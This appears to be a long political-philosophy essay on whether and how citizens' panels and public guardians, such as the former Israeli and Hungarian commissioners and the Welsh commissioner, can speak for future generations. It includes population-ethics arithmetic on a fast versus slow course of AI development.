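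The non-identity problem does not weaken this case much. Gosseries leaves open whether we can rule people we cannot harm, but a man born into slavery is under his master's power even if he exists only because the master introduced his parents. The people of 2300 would therefore have a strong claim that the government should not have installed the system without their say. A proxy's vote could not satisfy that claim, since they could never dismiss the proxy or reverse the vote. The claim instead supports not building such a system.

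The philosopher Tyler John makes a broader argument, which Schmidt and Barrett summarise. Governments owe their subjects legitimacy because of some relation between them, such as coercion, domination or subordination. John holds that whichever relation matters among the living also holds between generations. Domination is the most promising candidate, because republican theorists define it as having uncontrolled power to interfere with someone, whether or not one uses it. People in 2150 cannot stop us from poisoning their water, so we have this power over them even though today's police will not be there to coerce them.

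Coercion fits less well, since a threat needs someone to carry it out, and usually nobody will be there to do so. Domination among the living can be remedied by giving the weaker party some control, such as a vote or access to a court. The unborn cannot use either, and every generation has power over its successors however well it behaves. If John is right, governments owe future people a justification that those people cannot accept or reject. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that hypothetical consent might serve instead, which would require a panel to ask what later people could reasonably accept.

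### Leaving later citizens able to govern

A middle position is that democracy owes future people the means to govern themselves when their time comes, but not a vote now. Thompson bases his democratic trusteeship on this idea. He adapts it from John Locke, who held that people may take land for themselves if they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

Thompson designed his principle with the non-identity problem in mind, so it does not refer to particular people. Whoever is alive in 2150 will need some way of making decisions together. The principle allows a constitution to restrict later majorities where this keeps them competent, meaning able to form a settled and informed judgement. As far as possible, though, the constitution should let them change even the electoral system that defines a majority. Thompson worries about damage to customs as well as laws, because citizens who lose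 confidence in their form of government may never regain it.

Trusteeship also protects the assumption on which Beckman relies, that later people will keep the power to repeal what we leave them. Without that power, they would not rule themselves. *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (Beckman 2023) separates two demands of democratic legitimacy. People must be able to take part in decisions about law and policy, and they must be able to determine the rules of the political framework itself. Future people cannot take part in our decisions, but we can leave them a framework they can change.

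Thompson's trusteeship principle does not cover everything that the living might owe future people. He assumes that future citizens will have a democratic state, so he does not explain why there should be any future citizens. He accepts that justice gives some guidance about what we owe them, but wants trusteeship to supplement it because people disagree about what justice requires.

Fritsch (2023), in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, derives a similar duty from Aristotle's idea that free and equal citizens, who cannot all hold office at once, rule and are ruled in turn. Fritsch finds this idea in term limits, lotteries for office, and a majority's acceptance that it may lose the next election. A government that rigs constituency boundaries to stay in power violates this principle. Fritsch concludes that democrats are committed to letting others govern after them,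 and since democrats are mortal, those others include future generations.

Fritsch proposes three tests of a fair turn. A generation should hand on democratic institutions in at least as good a condition as it received them, the institutions should work well for the next generation, and they should flourish as democratic institutions. The second test extends indefinitely, because the next generation also needs to be able to pass on working institutions. A government therefore cannot ignore a danger just because it will only affect later generations. A generation that inherits damaged institutions also cannot simply pass them on in the same state. If the damage helped create wealth that the generation also inherited, Fritsch thinks it should use that wealth for repairs.

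He concludes that current institutions should represent future people better. But a right to rule when one's turn comes is not obviously a right to take part in someone else's turn. A party that may win the next election has no claim to a minister in the present cabinet, although it can sit in parliament and criticise the government, which the unborn cannot do. In Aristotle's city, those who step down also live under their successors' rule, which gives them a reason to govern with restraint, but no one governing today will live under the government of 2150. Taking turns therefore gives the living a good reason to preserve democratic institutions, but a weaker one to reserve seats for the unborn.

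### What a panel's mandate may claim

The convenor's answer determines what she can write in the panel's terms of reference.

| If she accepts | The mandate may claim |
|---|---|
| The all-affected principle and the types reply | The panel needs someone to speak for whoever is born later, and remains incomplete even then |
| Tännsjö's argument | Living members are enough, provided they look for the morally right answer and do not simply weigh their own interests |
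| Beckman's argument | The panel speaks for the living, who owe later people justice; a proxy is optional |
| John's argument | The panel must give reasons that later people could accept, but cannot say that they have accepted them |
| Thompson's trusteeship | The panel may oppose a measure because it would leave later citizens less able to govern themselves, without guessing which policies they will prefer |
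| Fritsch's taking of turns | The panel must consider whether democratic institutions will reach the next generation in working order |

The arguments that the panel is undemocratic without the unborn are not strong enough to invalidate its recommendations on ordinary questions, including most of those about the waste site. The convenor can instruct members to treat later people justly, and can appoint a proxy if she expects them to forget. If a proposal could take away later people's power to change course, she should also require the panel to examine that possibility separately before it weighs advantages and disadvantages. In either case, the panel's report should not say that it decided "on behalf of present and future citizens", because readers could think that future citizens had authorised it.

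## Which future people a stand-in would speak for, and with what weight

Terms of reference that appoint a stand-in to "represent future generations" leave open how many votes she should have and which future people she speaks for. The second question matters when the panel's decision affects who will exist, or whether anyone will.

### Dividing the seats

If 1,000 people will live in the future for each person alive now, a 100-seat body that gave out seats in proportion to numbers would leave the living with about a tenth of one seat. Zwarthoed notes the worry that "one voice, one vote" would give the future excessive priority, and adds that giving future people a say, but a smaller one, requires a further argument.

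Most proposals either set a smaller share or don't specify one. The political theorist Kristian Ekeli suggested 5 percent of the seats in a legislature, while Andrew Dobson, an early advocate of reserved seats, gave no figure. If organisers reserve 10 of the 100 seats, the living have nine times as many seats as future people, who outnumber them 1,000 to one. Each living person then counts 9,000 times as much as each future person, or 19,000 times as much at Ekeli's 5 percent.

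Ten reserved seats do not treat people as equals across time. Proportional seats would let about a hundred living appointees decide what future people want and outvote everyone else alive. No unborn person would have any influence over those appointees, so proportional seats are less fair than they look. Since neither division follows from equality, living people have to choose the share and defend it by explaining what the seats are for.

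John and MacAskill offer one such explanation. Their case rests on the vast number of future people, but they do not ask for seats in proportion. They imagine a parliament with a lower house for the living and an upper house for all future generations, in which a bill needs the consent of both. This weighs the two groups equally, so in the example above each living person gets 1,000 times the weight of each future person. They want each house to check the other so that neither present-focused nor future-focused laws dominate, which is a sensible aim but does not depend on how many people each house represents.

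A convenor who still wanted to use headcounts would have to decide whom to count. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill explains how they reach an expected 10¹⁴ future people. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, or ten million centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 10¹⁷ people, and a 0.1 percent chance of lasting that long reduces the expected number to 10¹⁴. This total counts only people in that unlikely future. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates about 10³⁰ lives, mostly digital minds spread across other planets and galaxies, and about 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions about such expansion. A stand-in for that population would mainly represent digital minds, which would need electricity but not clean water.

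The table assumes eight billion living people and, in its second row, ten billion births a century.

| Whom the organisers count | Future people | For each living person | Seats for the living, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People born in the next 50 years | 6.5 billion | 0.8 | 55 |
| People born in the next 3,000 years | 300 billion | about 40 | 2.6 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's expected number on Earth | 10¹⁴ | about 10,000 | 0.01 |
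| Newberry's expected number, mostly digital | 10³⁰ | about 10²⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

The panel's vote may also change how many future people there will be. If it recommends a policy that ends in extinction, there will be none, and under the proportional rule the stand-ins for future people should have had no seats on the panel.

### A fast course and a slow one

Deciding how many votes the stand-in gets does not settle how it should cast them. In an example with invented figures, a panel has to advise on two ways of developing advanced AI. If humanity dies out, welfare is zero, and if it survives, the same number of people will live under either course.

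| | Fast course | Slow course |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 99% |
| Welfare per person if it survives | 110 | 100 |
| Expected welfare (chance × welfare) | 88 | 99 |

Now suppose that the organisers consider three candidates for the future's seat. All of them care sincerely about future generations.

Asha speaks for whoever will actually exist. Her constituents will have 110 under the fast course and 100 under the slow one, so she votes for the fast course. She would vote the same way if the fast course gave humanity an 8 percent chance of survival, because her constituents, by definition, live only if humanity survives.

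Ben wants to maximize expected total welfare, so he compares 88 with 99 and votes for the slow course. The size of the future population doesn't affect his choice here, since it multiplies both figures equally. He would switch to the fast course if he thought it offered a better than 90 percent chance of survival, because 0.9 × 110 = 99.

Clara thinks that creating happy people is neither good nor bad in itself. In her view, extinction would deprive the unborn of nothing, so they have no say on survival and the living must judge that risk. She could still speak about the difference between 110 and 100 if the same people would exist on both courses. But because of the non-identity problem, the two courses would lead to different people within a generation or two, so she abstains on most of the decision.

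The convenor's phrase fits all three, and their votes are "fast", "slow" and "no view".

Ben's position also depends on how he turns wealth into welfare. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones compares the gains in consumption that AI might bring with the risk that it kills everyone. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking in his models. If people's risk aversion is 2 or more on the scale economists use, welfare has a ceiling, extra consumption soon adds very little, and only a much smaller risk is worth taking.

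The choice of welfare scale greatly changes how much risk Ben would accept. Suppose people now consume 20 times as much as would make life barely worth living, and the fast course raises this to 200 times. On the logarithmic scale, their welfare rises from 3.0 to 5.3, and Ben would take the fast course if its chance of survival were above 56 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, their welfare rises from 95 percent of its maximum to 99.5 percent, and he would require a chance of about 95 percent. To choose between these answers, he has to judge how much people he will never meet would value being rich.

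### People who may never exist

A farmer across the border exists whether or not her advocate succeeds, but the future people a stand-in speaks for may never exist if the stand-in fails. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), longtermists increasingly defend their position by pointing to risks that could prevent future generations from being born, and many of them name AI as the leading one this century. The people they want to protect will exist only if the catastrophe does not happen. As Schmidt and Barrett ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?"

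Tännsjö takes three terms from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people. Necessary people will exist whichever way a decision goes. Actual people will exist given what is decided. Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. When extinction is a possible outcome, no future person is necessary. Asha speaks for actual people. Ben also considers merely possible people, which is why he can object to extinction.

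Counting possible people is the most direct answer to Schmidt and Barrett's question, but it can lead a body to choose a larger population with less happy lives. Tännsjö imagines a choice between policy A, under which ten billion people will live very happy lives, and policy B, under which eleven billion different people will live lives barely worth living. A representative of whoever comes to exist will have satisfied constituents under either policy, so she cannot help the body choose. If every possible person instead has a representative with one vote, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion and the body chooses B, which seems worse.

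Tännsjö then tries giving each possible person votes in proportion to what they would gain by living. If a very happy life is worth 90 and a life barely worth living is worth 1, Policy A wins by 900 billion to 11 billion. But a third policy that created a trillion people with lives barely worth living would beat Policy A by 1,000 billion to 900 billion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, but recognises that many people would not want their institutions to follow total utilitarianism.

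Ben may be right about extinction, and his arithmetic is easy to check, but a convenor who gives him the only seat for future people has chosen a contested moral theory for the panel. If he sits as the voice of "future generations", members may not notice that choice.

Clara's theory is contested too. It is a person-affecting view, which holds that people may create happy lives but need not. Elliott Thornley, in an abstract listed with *The case for strong longtermism*, argues that every version of this view has problems. Suppose a couple could have a happy child or a different, even happier one. Narrow versions permit either choice, while wide versions require the happier child if the couple has one at all. Thornley thinks that narrow versions imply at least one of three implausible verdicts in a more complicated case, and that wide versions fail when the choices come one after another.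 Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and a panel will not settle it in four weekends.

### Minimum standards and the shape of the future

A stand-in can be useful without taking a position on whether it is better for more people to exist. Schmidt and Barrett report that many political philosophers believe we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below some threshold of sufficiency, or in conditions that violate their rights. A stand-in guided by this view would ask whether the people living under each proposal, whoever they are, will have enough.

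If the threshold in the AI example is 60, both courses meet it and the stand-in has no preference between them. But if the panel learned that the fast course also carried a 10 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship in which most people lived far below 60, she would have a strong objection. That objection would not depend on any claim about the value of creating people.

She would not object to extinction, however, because no one falls below the threshold if no one is born. Taken alone, a duty to prevent bad lives would even count in favour of extinction. Schmidt and Barrett see a similar problem for anyone who thinks justice is only the absence of injustice, since a world without people contains no injustice. They expect most readers to find this absurd, even though the duty would be only one consideration. If we try to avoid this conclusion by promoting as much justice as possible, we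 get the odd result that a country becomes more just as its population grows.

Another argument for the far future assumes that it will contain people. Southan (2022), summarising work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, notes that it is controversial whether adding worthwhile lives to the population is good in itself. Greaves and MacAskill therefore also suppose a large future population of roughly fixed size and ask how we could raise its average well-being. An AI system that entrenched bad values would lower that average for a very long time, so a stand-in who relied on this argument would have good grounds to oppose it. But because the argument assumes survival, it leads her to agree with Asha on the choice between fast and slow, and someone else on the panel has to consider whether humanity survives.

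### What the living stand to lose

People alive today can object to extinction risk on their own behalf. If eight billion people face a 20 percent chance of extinction under the fast course and a 1 percent chance under the slow one, the expected death toll is about 1.5 billion higher under the fast course. A panel member could find that alarming without any theory about the unborn. Schmidt and Barrett cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that most measures to reduce extinction risk would pass the cost-benefit tests that rich countries already use, even if governments counted only people alive now.

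This argument justifies less than longtermists want. Schmidt and Barrett point out that it may not show that tiny reductions in risk are enormously important, or that extinction is much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover. A pandemic that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone are almost the same threat to a member thinking of her own survival, but a longtermist considers the second far worse because it also prevents future generations from existing.

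The living may also have something to gain from taking the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if they care only about their own lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which did not kill them would develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the chance of annihilation is x, launching at once beats never launching when

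(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

In Bostrom's models, when people can wait while safety research reduces the danger, some delay is usually best, though seldom more than a few years unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He calls his approach person-affecting and leaves for later work an impersonal analysis, which would extend to all possible future generations. He also finds that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and have decades ahead of them.

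On Bostrom's assumptions, a panel that considered only its members' life expectancy could vote for the fast course, and Ben would oppose it. In that case, the share of votes given to future people would matter a great deal.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticizes the calculation in *Full speed ahead!* for leaving out much of what living people want. He cares about later generations, but says Bostrom's analysis counts people's concern only for others alive today. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95 percent, or even a 1 percent, chance of being killed for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

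His first objection matters for a convenor because a grandmother on the panel who wants her family to continue after her has her own interest in survival, and can speak for it without a proxy. Clara, as one of the living, can vote against the fast course on the same ground. But such concern weakens with distance. Tännsjö thinks it covers our children, their children and at most one or two more generations, so it gives the panel a reason to avoid extinction this century, but much less reason to care whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million.

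### Doubts about very large numbers

Longtermists reply that the large number of future people should make up for our lack of feeling for them. There are several objections to this argument, and each affects how much weight a stand-in deserves.

Some philosophers deny that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a large harm to one. Suppose that digging a deep waste store would kill a miner, while a shallow store would give each of a billion later people a day's headache. On this non-aggregative view, we should spare the miner. The view can also favour future people, since one person poisoned in 2150 has a stronger claim than millions of electricity customers who would each save a few coins today. Karri Heikkinen uses such views to challenge strong longtermism, in another abstract listed with *The case for strong longtermism*. These views give a convenor a good reason to ignore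 headcounts, because a single stand-in can describe the worst thing that a proposal would do to any later person, and fifty more would add nothing that matters.

How long humanity will last is also uncertain. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 percent in every century, humanity would survive about nine more centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, some 90 billion people would come after us, about 11 for each person now alive. Schmidt and Barrett say that to get far beyond such numbers, longtermists arguably have to accept the time-of-perils hypothesis, that the risk will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next century or so. They call this hypothesis controversial. The number of future people cancels out in Ben's choice between fast and slow, but it matters a great deal if the panel has to divide a budget between AI safety and hospitals.

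Counting very large numbers of future people also lets tiny probabilities settle decisions, as when a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk outweighs a million lives saved for certain. Schmidt and Barrett note that many people find such conclusions fanatical. Responding to a similar, earlier claim by Bostrom, Häggström wrote that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took it literally as a guide to policy. A stand-in whose votes reflected expected numbers would win every argument in which she could claim a tiny effect on the odds of extinction. She might sincerely believe in the effect, but nobody on the panel could measure it.

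Evidence about AI itself also matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that doubts about the main arguments for catastrophe from AI would weaken the case for longtermism more broadly, and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. In the example, a panel persuaded that the fast course has a 95 percent chance of survival would find Ben on Asha's side, since 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. They would still disagree about whom they represent, but the panel could vote without settling that.

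### Giving stand-ins different briefs

A convenor who cannot decide between these theories could appoint several stand-ins and tell each, in writing, whom to speak for. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one participant defends the paper's person-affecting stance as a possible "caucus in a 'moral parliament'", one voice among several in a complicated ethical view, rather than as the view to adopt all things considered. Setälä's proposal for several representatives in one forum would fit this well, but the organisers would now choose representatives who disagree about who their constituents are, as well as about what those people need.

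With Asha, Ben and Clara all present, the panel could ask each of them what would change their vote. Ben would name a probability, which AI researchers could debate in front of the members. Asha would have to admit that no probability would change her vote, which is a strong reason not to make her the only stand-in on a question of survival. Clara would tell the members that the unborn cannot help them with that question and that they must take responsibility for the risk themselves.

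The convenor would still have to decide how many votes each brief should carry, and population ethics offers no agreed way to do it. She could avoid the problem by giving the stand-ins a right to speak and to receive a written reply, but no vote. If she gives them votes, the terms of reference should state how many, the time horizon and whether possible people count, so that members and the public can object to those choices.

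## Appointing a guardian outside the body

A convenor can have someone speak for future people without giving that person a place on the panel. A guardian holds a separate public office, such as commissioner or ombudsman, and has a duty to defend future people's interests. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each created such an office, with quite different powers. Israel's parliament closed its office after five years, and Hungary's parliament reduced its office to a deputy's post after less than four, so a convenor can learn how guardians fail as well as what they can do.

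### Three offices and their powers

The political scientist Graham Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, compared the three.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2001 to 2006 | 2008 to 2011, then a deputy's post | Since 2016 |
| Who appoints | The Speaker of parliament, from a shortlist drawn up by three legislators and three academics | Parliament | Welsh ministers |
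| Subjects | Everything before parliament except defence and foreign affairs | Mainly the environment | All the work of the Welsh Government and other listed public bodies |
| Can delay | Bills in committee, while preparing an opinion | Official decisions that risk irreversible damage | Nothing |

The Israeli commissioner worked inside the legislature, the Knesset. A booklet by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), which the World Future Council put online ten years after the office closed, contains a translation of the 2001 statute. Under that statute, the Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill, and he told the Speaker which ones mattered to future generations. Committee chairs had to invite him to their debates on those bills and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of his opinion went to the full parliament with the bill. He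 could also demand documents from any body that the state auditor inspected, although a minister could withhold them on grounds of security, foreign relations or public safety. He had no vote and could not block a bill.

The right to reasonable time turned out to be the strongest power of Shlomo Shoham, the only person to hold the post, because it let him delay legislation. He wrote that he seldom used it, and then only behind the scenes, because delays made enemies on all sides. The World Future Council nevertheless argues that the office had an informal veto over lawmaking, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, an entry in a directory of sustainable development councils.

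Decisions that Shoham changed are hard to document, partly because of how he worked. If a committee agreed changes to a bill with him in advance, he did not have to submit an opinion, so his most successful interventions may have left no trace. He promoted a bill to protect the Mediterranean coast, and he sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law after the pension funds had run into deficit. The booklet does not show whether that law would have been different without him.

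Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008. The campaign group Védegylet (Protect the Future) had lobbied for the post with the president's support, and by December the office had about 40 staff, according to a poster by the research project CONVERGE. According to an OECD presentation, the office was originally meant to cover social and children's rights and to oversee companies and private individuals. Parliament instead created an environmental ombudsman whose powers applied mainly to the state.

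Fülöp received more than 200 substantial complaints a year from the public and based much of his agenda on them. He could investigate them and challenge laws in the Constitutional Court, but he never used his power to suspend official decisions. According to Smith, Fülöp had too few staff to sustain its use and thought it would shift his office from overseeing government to governing.

The Welsh commissioner has no comparable power over laws or decisions. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires the Welsh Government and 43 other public bodies and boards to consider future generations. The commissioner advises them, reviews what they do, makes recommendations, and publishes an assessment a year before each election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Hungary's Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights reports that the Welsh commissioner has about 20 staff, including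 people on loan from other public organisations.

### How two guardians lost their powers

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and its members then considered a bill to abolish the post. They objected to his claim to represent the unborn. According to a later review by the Knesset's research centre, which Smith cites, they also thought that the office cost too much and interfered too much in their work. Smith gives no figure, so the complaint about cost is hard to judge. On interference, the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes one member, who said that the commissioner had not kept facts apart from moral judgements, "depriving us of our role". Some religious politicians also suspected him of a secular bias. Shoham thought that the criticism grew with his influence.

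In 2011 Hungary's Fidesz government brought in a new constitution, which Smith describes as an attempt to remove many of the checks on the state. The Library of the Hungarian Parliament explains that in January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with deputies for future generations and for national minorities, replaced the country's four separate ombudsmen. The Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011* set out the new arrangement.

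The commissioner and the deputy can still comment on draft laws and receive petitions, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development. But Smith found that the deputy had a tiny staff and needed the general ombudsman's agreement to investigate or give an opinion. Fülöp's office had clashed publicly with wealthy supporters of the government, which made it vulnerable. Smith suggests that the post survived because the government came to see protecting future generations as a nationalist cause.

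Hungary's government wanted fewer checks of every kind and would probably have weakened its guardian whatever the commissioner did. Hungary is therefore weaker evidence against guardians than Israel, where the office itself caused the resentment. Neither commissioner made much use of his strongest power, so restraint is not enough to protect a guardian.

### Wales after ten years

The Welsh office has lasted and has been rated highly. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, a student thesis (Kopča, 2024), reports a 2023 study by von Knebel that rated nine institutions from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. Wales scored highest, at 4.1, and Israel scored 1.5. But two of the dimensions were longevity and public reception, so an office loses marks if legislators close it because it annoyed them. Von Knebel also acknowledged that the method could not identify specific changes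 the institutions had achieved.

People who have examined how the Welsh Act works in practice are less impressed. The Wales Audit Office warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, and Derek Walker, the present commissioner, told the BBC he was frustrated with progress. In the government's March 2026 reply to his latest report, Hutt (2026), the minister responsible, thanked him for his "constructive challenge" and wrote that the Act underpins everything the Welsh Government does.

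Walker still called progress slow and uneven before the election that spring. In evidence to the Senedd, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales asked it to set up a Committee for the Future like those in Finland and Lithuania. Its members would be sitting legislators, giving the subject a place inside parliament, which his own office lacks. In a tenth-anniversary statement, the Commissioner also claims that the role has influenced policy on education, transport, the economy, health and climate. This is plausible but difficult to test, because the Act would oblige public bodies to think ahead even without a commissioner.

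His strategy for 2023 to 2030 focuses partly on AI. According to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), he wants Wales to adopt AI in ways that support human rights, social well-being and fairness, and is concerned about gaps in skills, infrastructure and data. Almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills. These problems mostly affect people alive now, whereas longtermists worry about extinction and lock-in, over which a devolved government has little control.

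### A UN envoy on hold and a commissioner for fairness

The United Nations has considered appointing a guardian for future generations worldwide. In September 2024 its members adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it they "took note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. In diplomatic language, "took note" acknowledges a proposal without approving it. According to the United Nations University, a senior official said two weeks later that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks".

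By August 2026 the envoy post was still empty. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, explains that the member states' budget committee declined to fund it in June 2025, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out. UN staff had finished the envoy's terms of reference by July 2025, but the UN's official page tracking the proposal, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, finds some encouragement in less visible work. The UN has planned a network of officials responsible for future generations across its agencies, Jamaica and the Netherlands have convened a group of supportive governments, and the General Assembly will review the Declaration in 2028.

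Even a fully funded envoy would have had no power over any decision. The School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* lists the planned tasks as helping governments apply the Declaration, linking it to negotiations on other global issues, and encouraging UN agencies to act on it. The School suggests that philanthropists could pay for the envoy. That would bypass the budget committee, but critics could then ask whether the envoy spoke for future people or for the donors.

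In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen's European Commission gained a portfolio for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, held by the Commission's youngest member, Glenn Micallef (Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, 2026). Micallef is not a guardian in the sense used here, because he belongs to the executive whose proposals a guardian would have to criticise.

The European Commission published Micallef's strategy in March 2026, drawing on the 2025 citizens' panel. The Commission promises an index of fairness between generations, continued checks on how major proposals affect young people, and a progress report in early 2028, in time for the UN review. It will also ask its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI. None of the actions listed for fair policymaking lets Micallef delay a proposal on behalf of people not yet born. Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational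 fairness strategy* (2026) describes the document as non-binding. The Jesuit organisation JESC, which had campaigned for a commissioner responsible for future generations, calls the strategy a cautious first step in its *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*.

### Smith's three challenges

Smith thinks the Israeli and Hungarian cases show three weaknesses in the legitimacy of such offices: nobody elects them, one person has to speak for many different interests, and politicians can easily abolish them.

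He answers the complaint that an unelected office should not constrain lawmakers with the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon's idea of "derivative legitimacy". The office gets its legitimacy from the elected parliament, which creates it to correct a known fault in the political system and can change or close it later. Democracies have long had unelected oversight bodies. Ancient Athens, for example, chose some of its overseers and auditors by lot. The complaint would be stronger against a permanent body with a veto, but none of the three offices was one.

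This reply makes it harder to deal with the office's fragility. If a guardian is legitimate because parliament can close the office, parliament can also close it when the guardian becomes inconvenient. Most other watchdogs have allies, such as patients or parents, who would protest, but a guardian's constituents do not exist yet, so a government loses little political support by abolishing the office. Jonathan Boston, whom Smith quotes, adds that a guardian will make enemies of everyone who would lose from long-term policies, while few influential groups will expect the office to advance their interests.

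The problem of plural interests is that a guardian must speak for people whose interests differ. Future generations will include rich and poor, and a policy that suits most of them may ruin some, so the philosopher Simon Caney objects to treating them as an aggregate. A guardian must also choose a few issues out of hundreds, and cannot do so on scientific evidence alone. Fodor's (2013) master's thesis, *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, based partly on interviews, found that four guardian institutions worked without a precise definition of the future generations they represented.

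Shoham thought he could stay neutral by trying to leave later people as many choices as possible. Smith answers that the living disagree about which choices should stay open, especially where they follow different religions. A guardian who focuses on basic needs faces a similar problem, because people must agree on what counts as a need and who should get help first. Karnein suggests having several commissioners, perhaps one each for the near, medium and long term. Smith thinks this would help only a little, since a few commissioners would still come from a small and privileged part of society.

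### Tying the office to a mini-public

Smith's remedy is to make public participation, especially mini-publics, part of the office's regular work. He admits this seems odd, since many researchers partly blame the public for short-termism. But he expects people to think further ahead in a mini-public than in their everyday choices. Selection by lot also makes it harder for groups that profit from present arrangements to influence the result.

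A mini-public could decide which complaints to the office are justified, advise on a controversial bill, or choose which issues the guardian should take up first. Smith would make these panels a routine part of the office's work, so that a guardian could not call them only when it suits her. He also cites Polish mayors who have promised to carry out any recommendation that more than 80 percent of a citizens' assembly supports, while keeping discretion over those with 50 to 80 percent support.

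Guardians have so far tried less demanding forms of participation. Fülöp's complaints system helped him find problems, but such systems mostly attract people who are already confident and politically active. The Welsh office consulted 1,300 people on its plan for 2017 to 2023 through an online tool, workshops and conversations. It did not publish their social backgrounds, and they had little chance to work through difficult trade-offs together.

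Mini-publics seem most likely to help with the fragility of a guardian's office. Citizens who have worked with a guardian may defend the office, and politicians may hesitate to close something that ordinary voters take part in. But a hundred people are a small constituency. The Israeli office planned a public council of scientists, clergy and other public figures, and the Knesset closed the office anyway. The Welsh office has survived, but that could be because it consults widely or because it cannot delay anything.

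Such panels would help less with plural interests. A panel that included Orthodox and secular Israelis might have noticed a secular bias that Shoham missed. Smith argues that people in different social positions will judge future people's interests differently, and that a guardian who hears all of them will judge better. But differences of opinion among living people are not differences of interest among future people. On nuclear waste, members may differ in region, income, faith and politics, yet all of them would have to pay for a deep store and none will drink the water in 2150. Every possible member is therefore on the same side of that conflict, however carefully the organisers draw the sample. A guardian who takes her view of the future from such a panel may give up the independence that justified her post.

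Relying on living supporters could also change which issues a guardian chooses. In *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) urged the Welsh government that had come to power in May 2026 to avoid short-term fixes because they were already hurting people. He attributed rising spending on poor health to delays in prevention, and higher household bills to a failure to invest in energy resilience. This is a sensible way to get a government to listen, but it works only where present and future people want the same thing. Future people most need a guardian when a policy would burden living people and benefit only later generations.

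The objection that nobody elected the guardian also applies to the panel members. They resemble the population, which may reassure the public, but a parliament that resents one unelected adviser could easily resent a hundred unelected panel members too.

Smith himself calls participation a second-best solution, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, concludes that no single reform can overcome short-termism. Smith's remedy would be safer if the mini-public had limited power over the guardian. The law should set the guardian's duty to speak for later people, and the mini-public should advise on matters that living people can judge, such as whether the guardian has overlooked some group or how to share the cost of a long-term policy. The mini-public should not be able to stop the guardian from criticising the living generation.

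### What a guardian could do for a panel

In Smith's scheme panels serve the guardian, but a guardian could also assist a panel by giving evidence, helping to draft the question, or reviewing the result. Citizens would still hold every seat and every vote.

As a witness, she would appear before the nuclear waste panel alongside the engineers and economists. Following the model of the Israeli rules, the organisers would send her the programme early, give her time to prepare, and put a summary of her opinion in the members' papers. If she has a legal right to official documents, she could obtain leakage estimates that the members could not. She should say which future people she is speaking for. She should also keep her facts apart from her moral judgements, which the Knesset member thought Shoham had failed to do. Members could question her, ask to hear someone who disagrees, and ignore her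 if they chose.

A guardian could have more influence by helping to write the body's question than by testifying. "Which store offers electricity customers the best value?" leaves out people living in 2150 before members have heard any evidence, whereas "Which store should we build, given its costs and risks for as long as the waste is dangerous?" includes them. But the question is supposed to be neutral and a guardian is an advocate, so she should not write it alone. Members are poorly placed to notice bias in the question they are given, so her mistakes there would do more harm than mistakes in her testimony. The authority could instead send her a draft and publish her objections with its reply.

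As a reviewer, the guardian would read the recommendations before the authority responds to them. She could publish an opinion beside them, as the Knesset did with its bills, and ask the members to meet again if they had missed a serious effect on later people. The Hungarian test of irreversible damage would be a good ground for such a request, for example if the panel wanted to seal the waste so that nobody could ever retrieve it. The delay should have a fixed length, perhaps ninety days, because otherwise she would in effect have a veto over citizens who may have spent longer on the evidence than she has.

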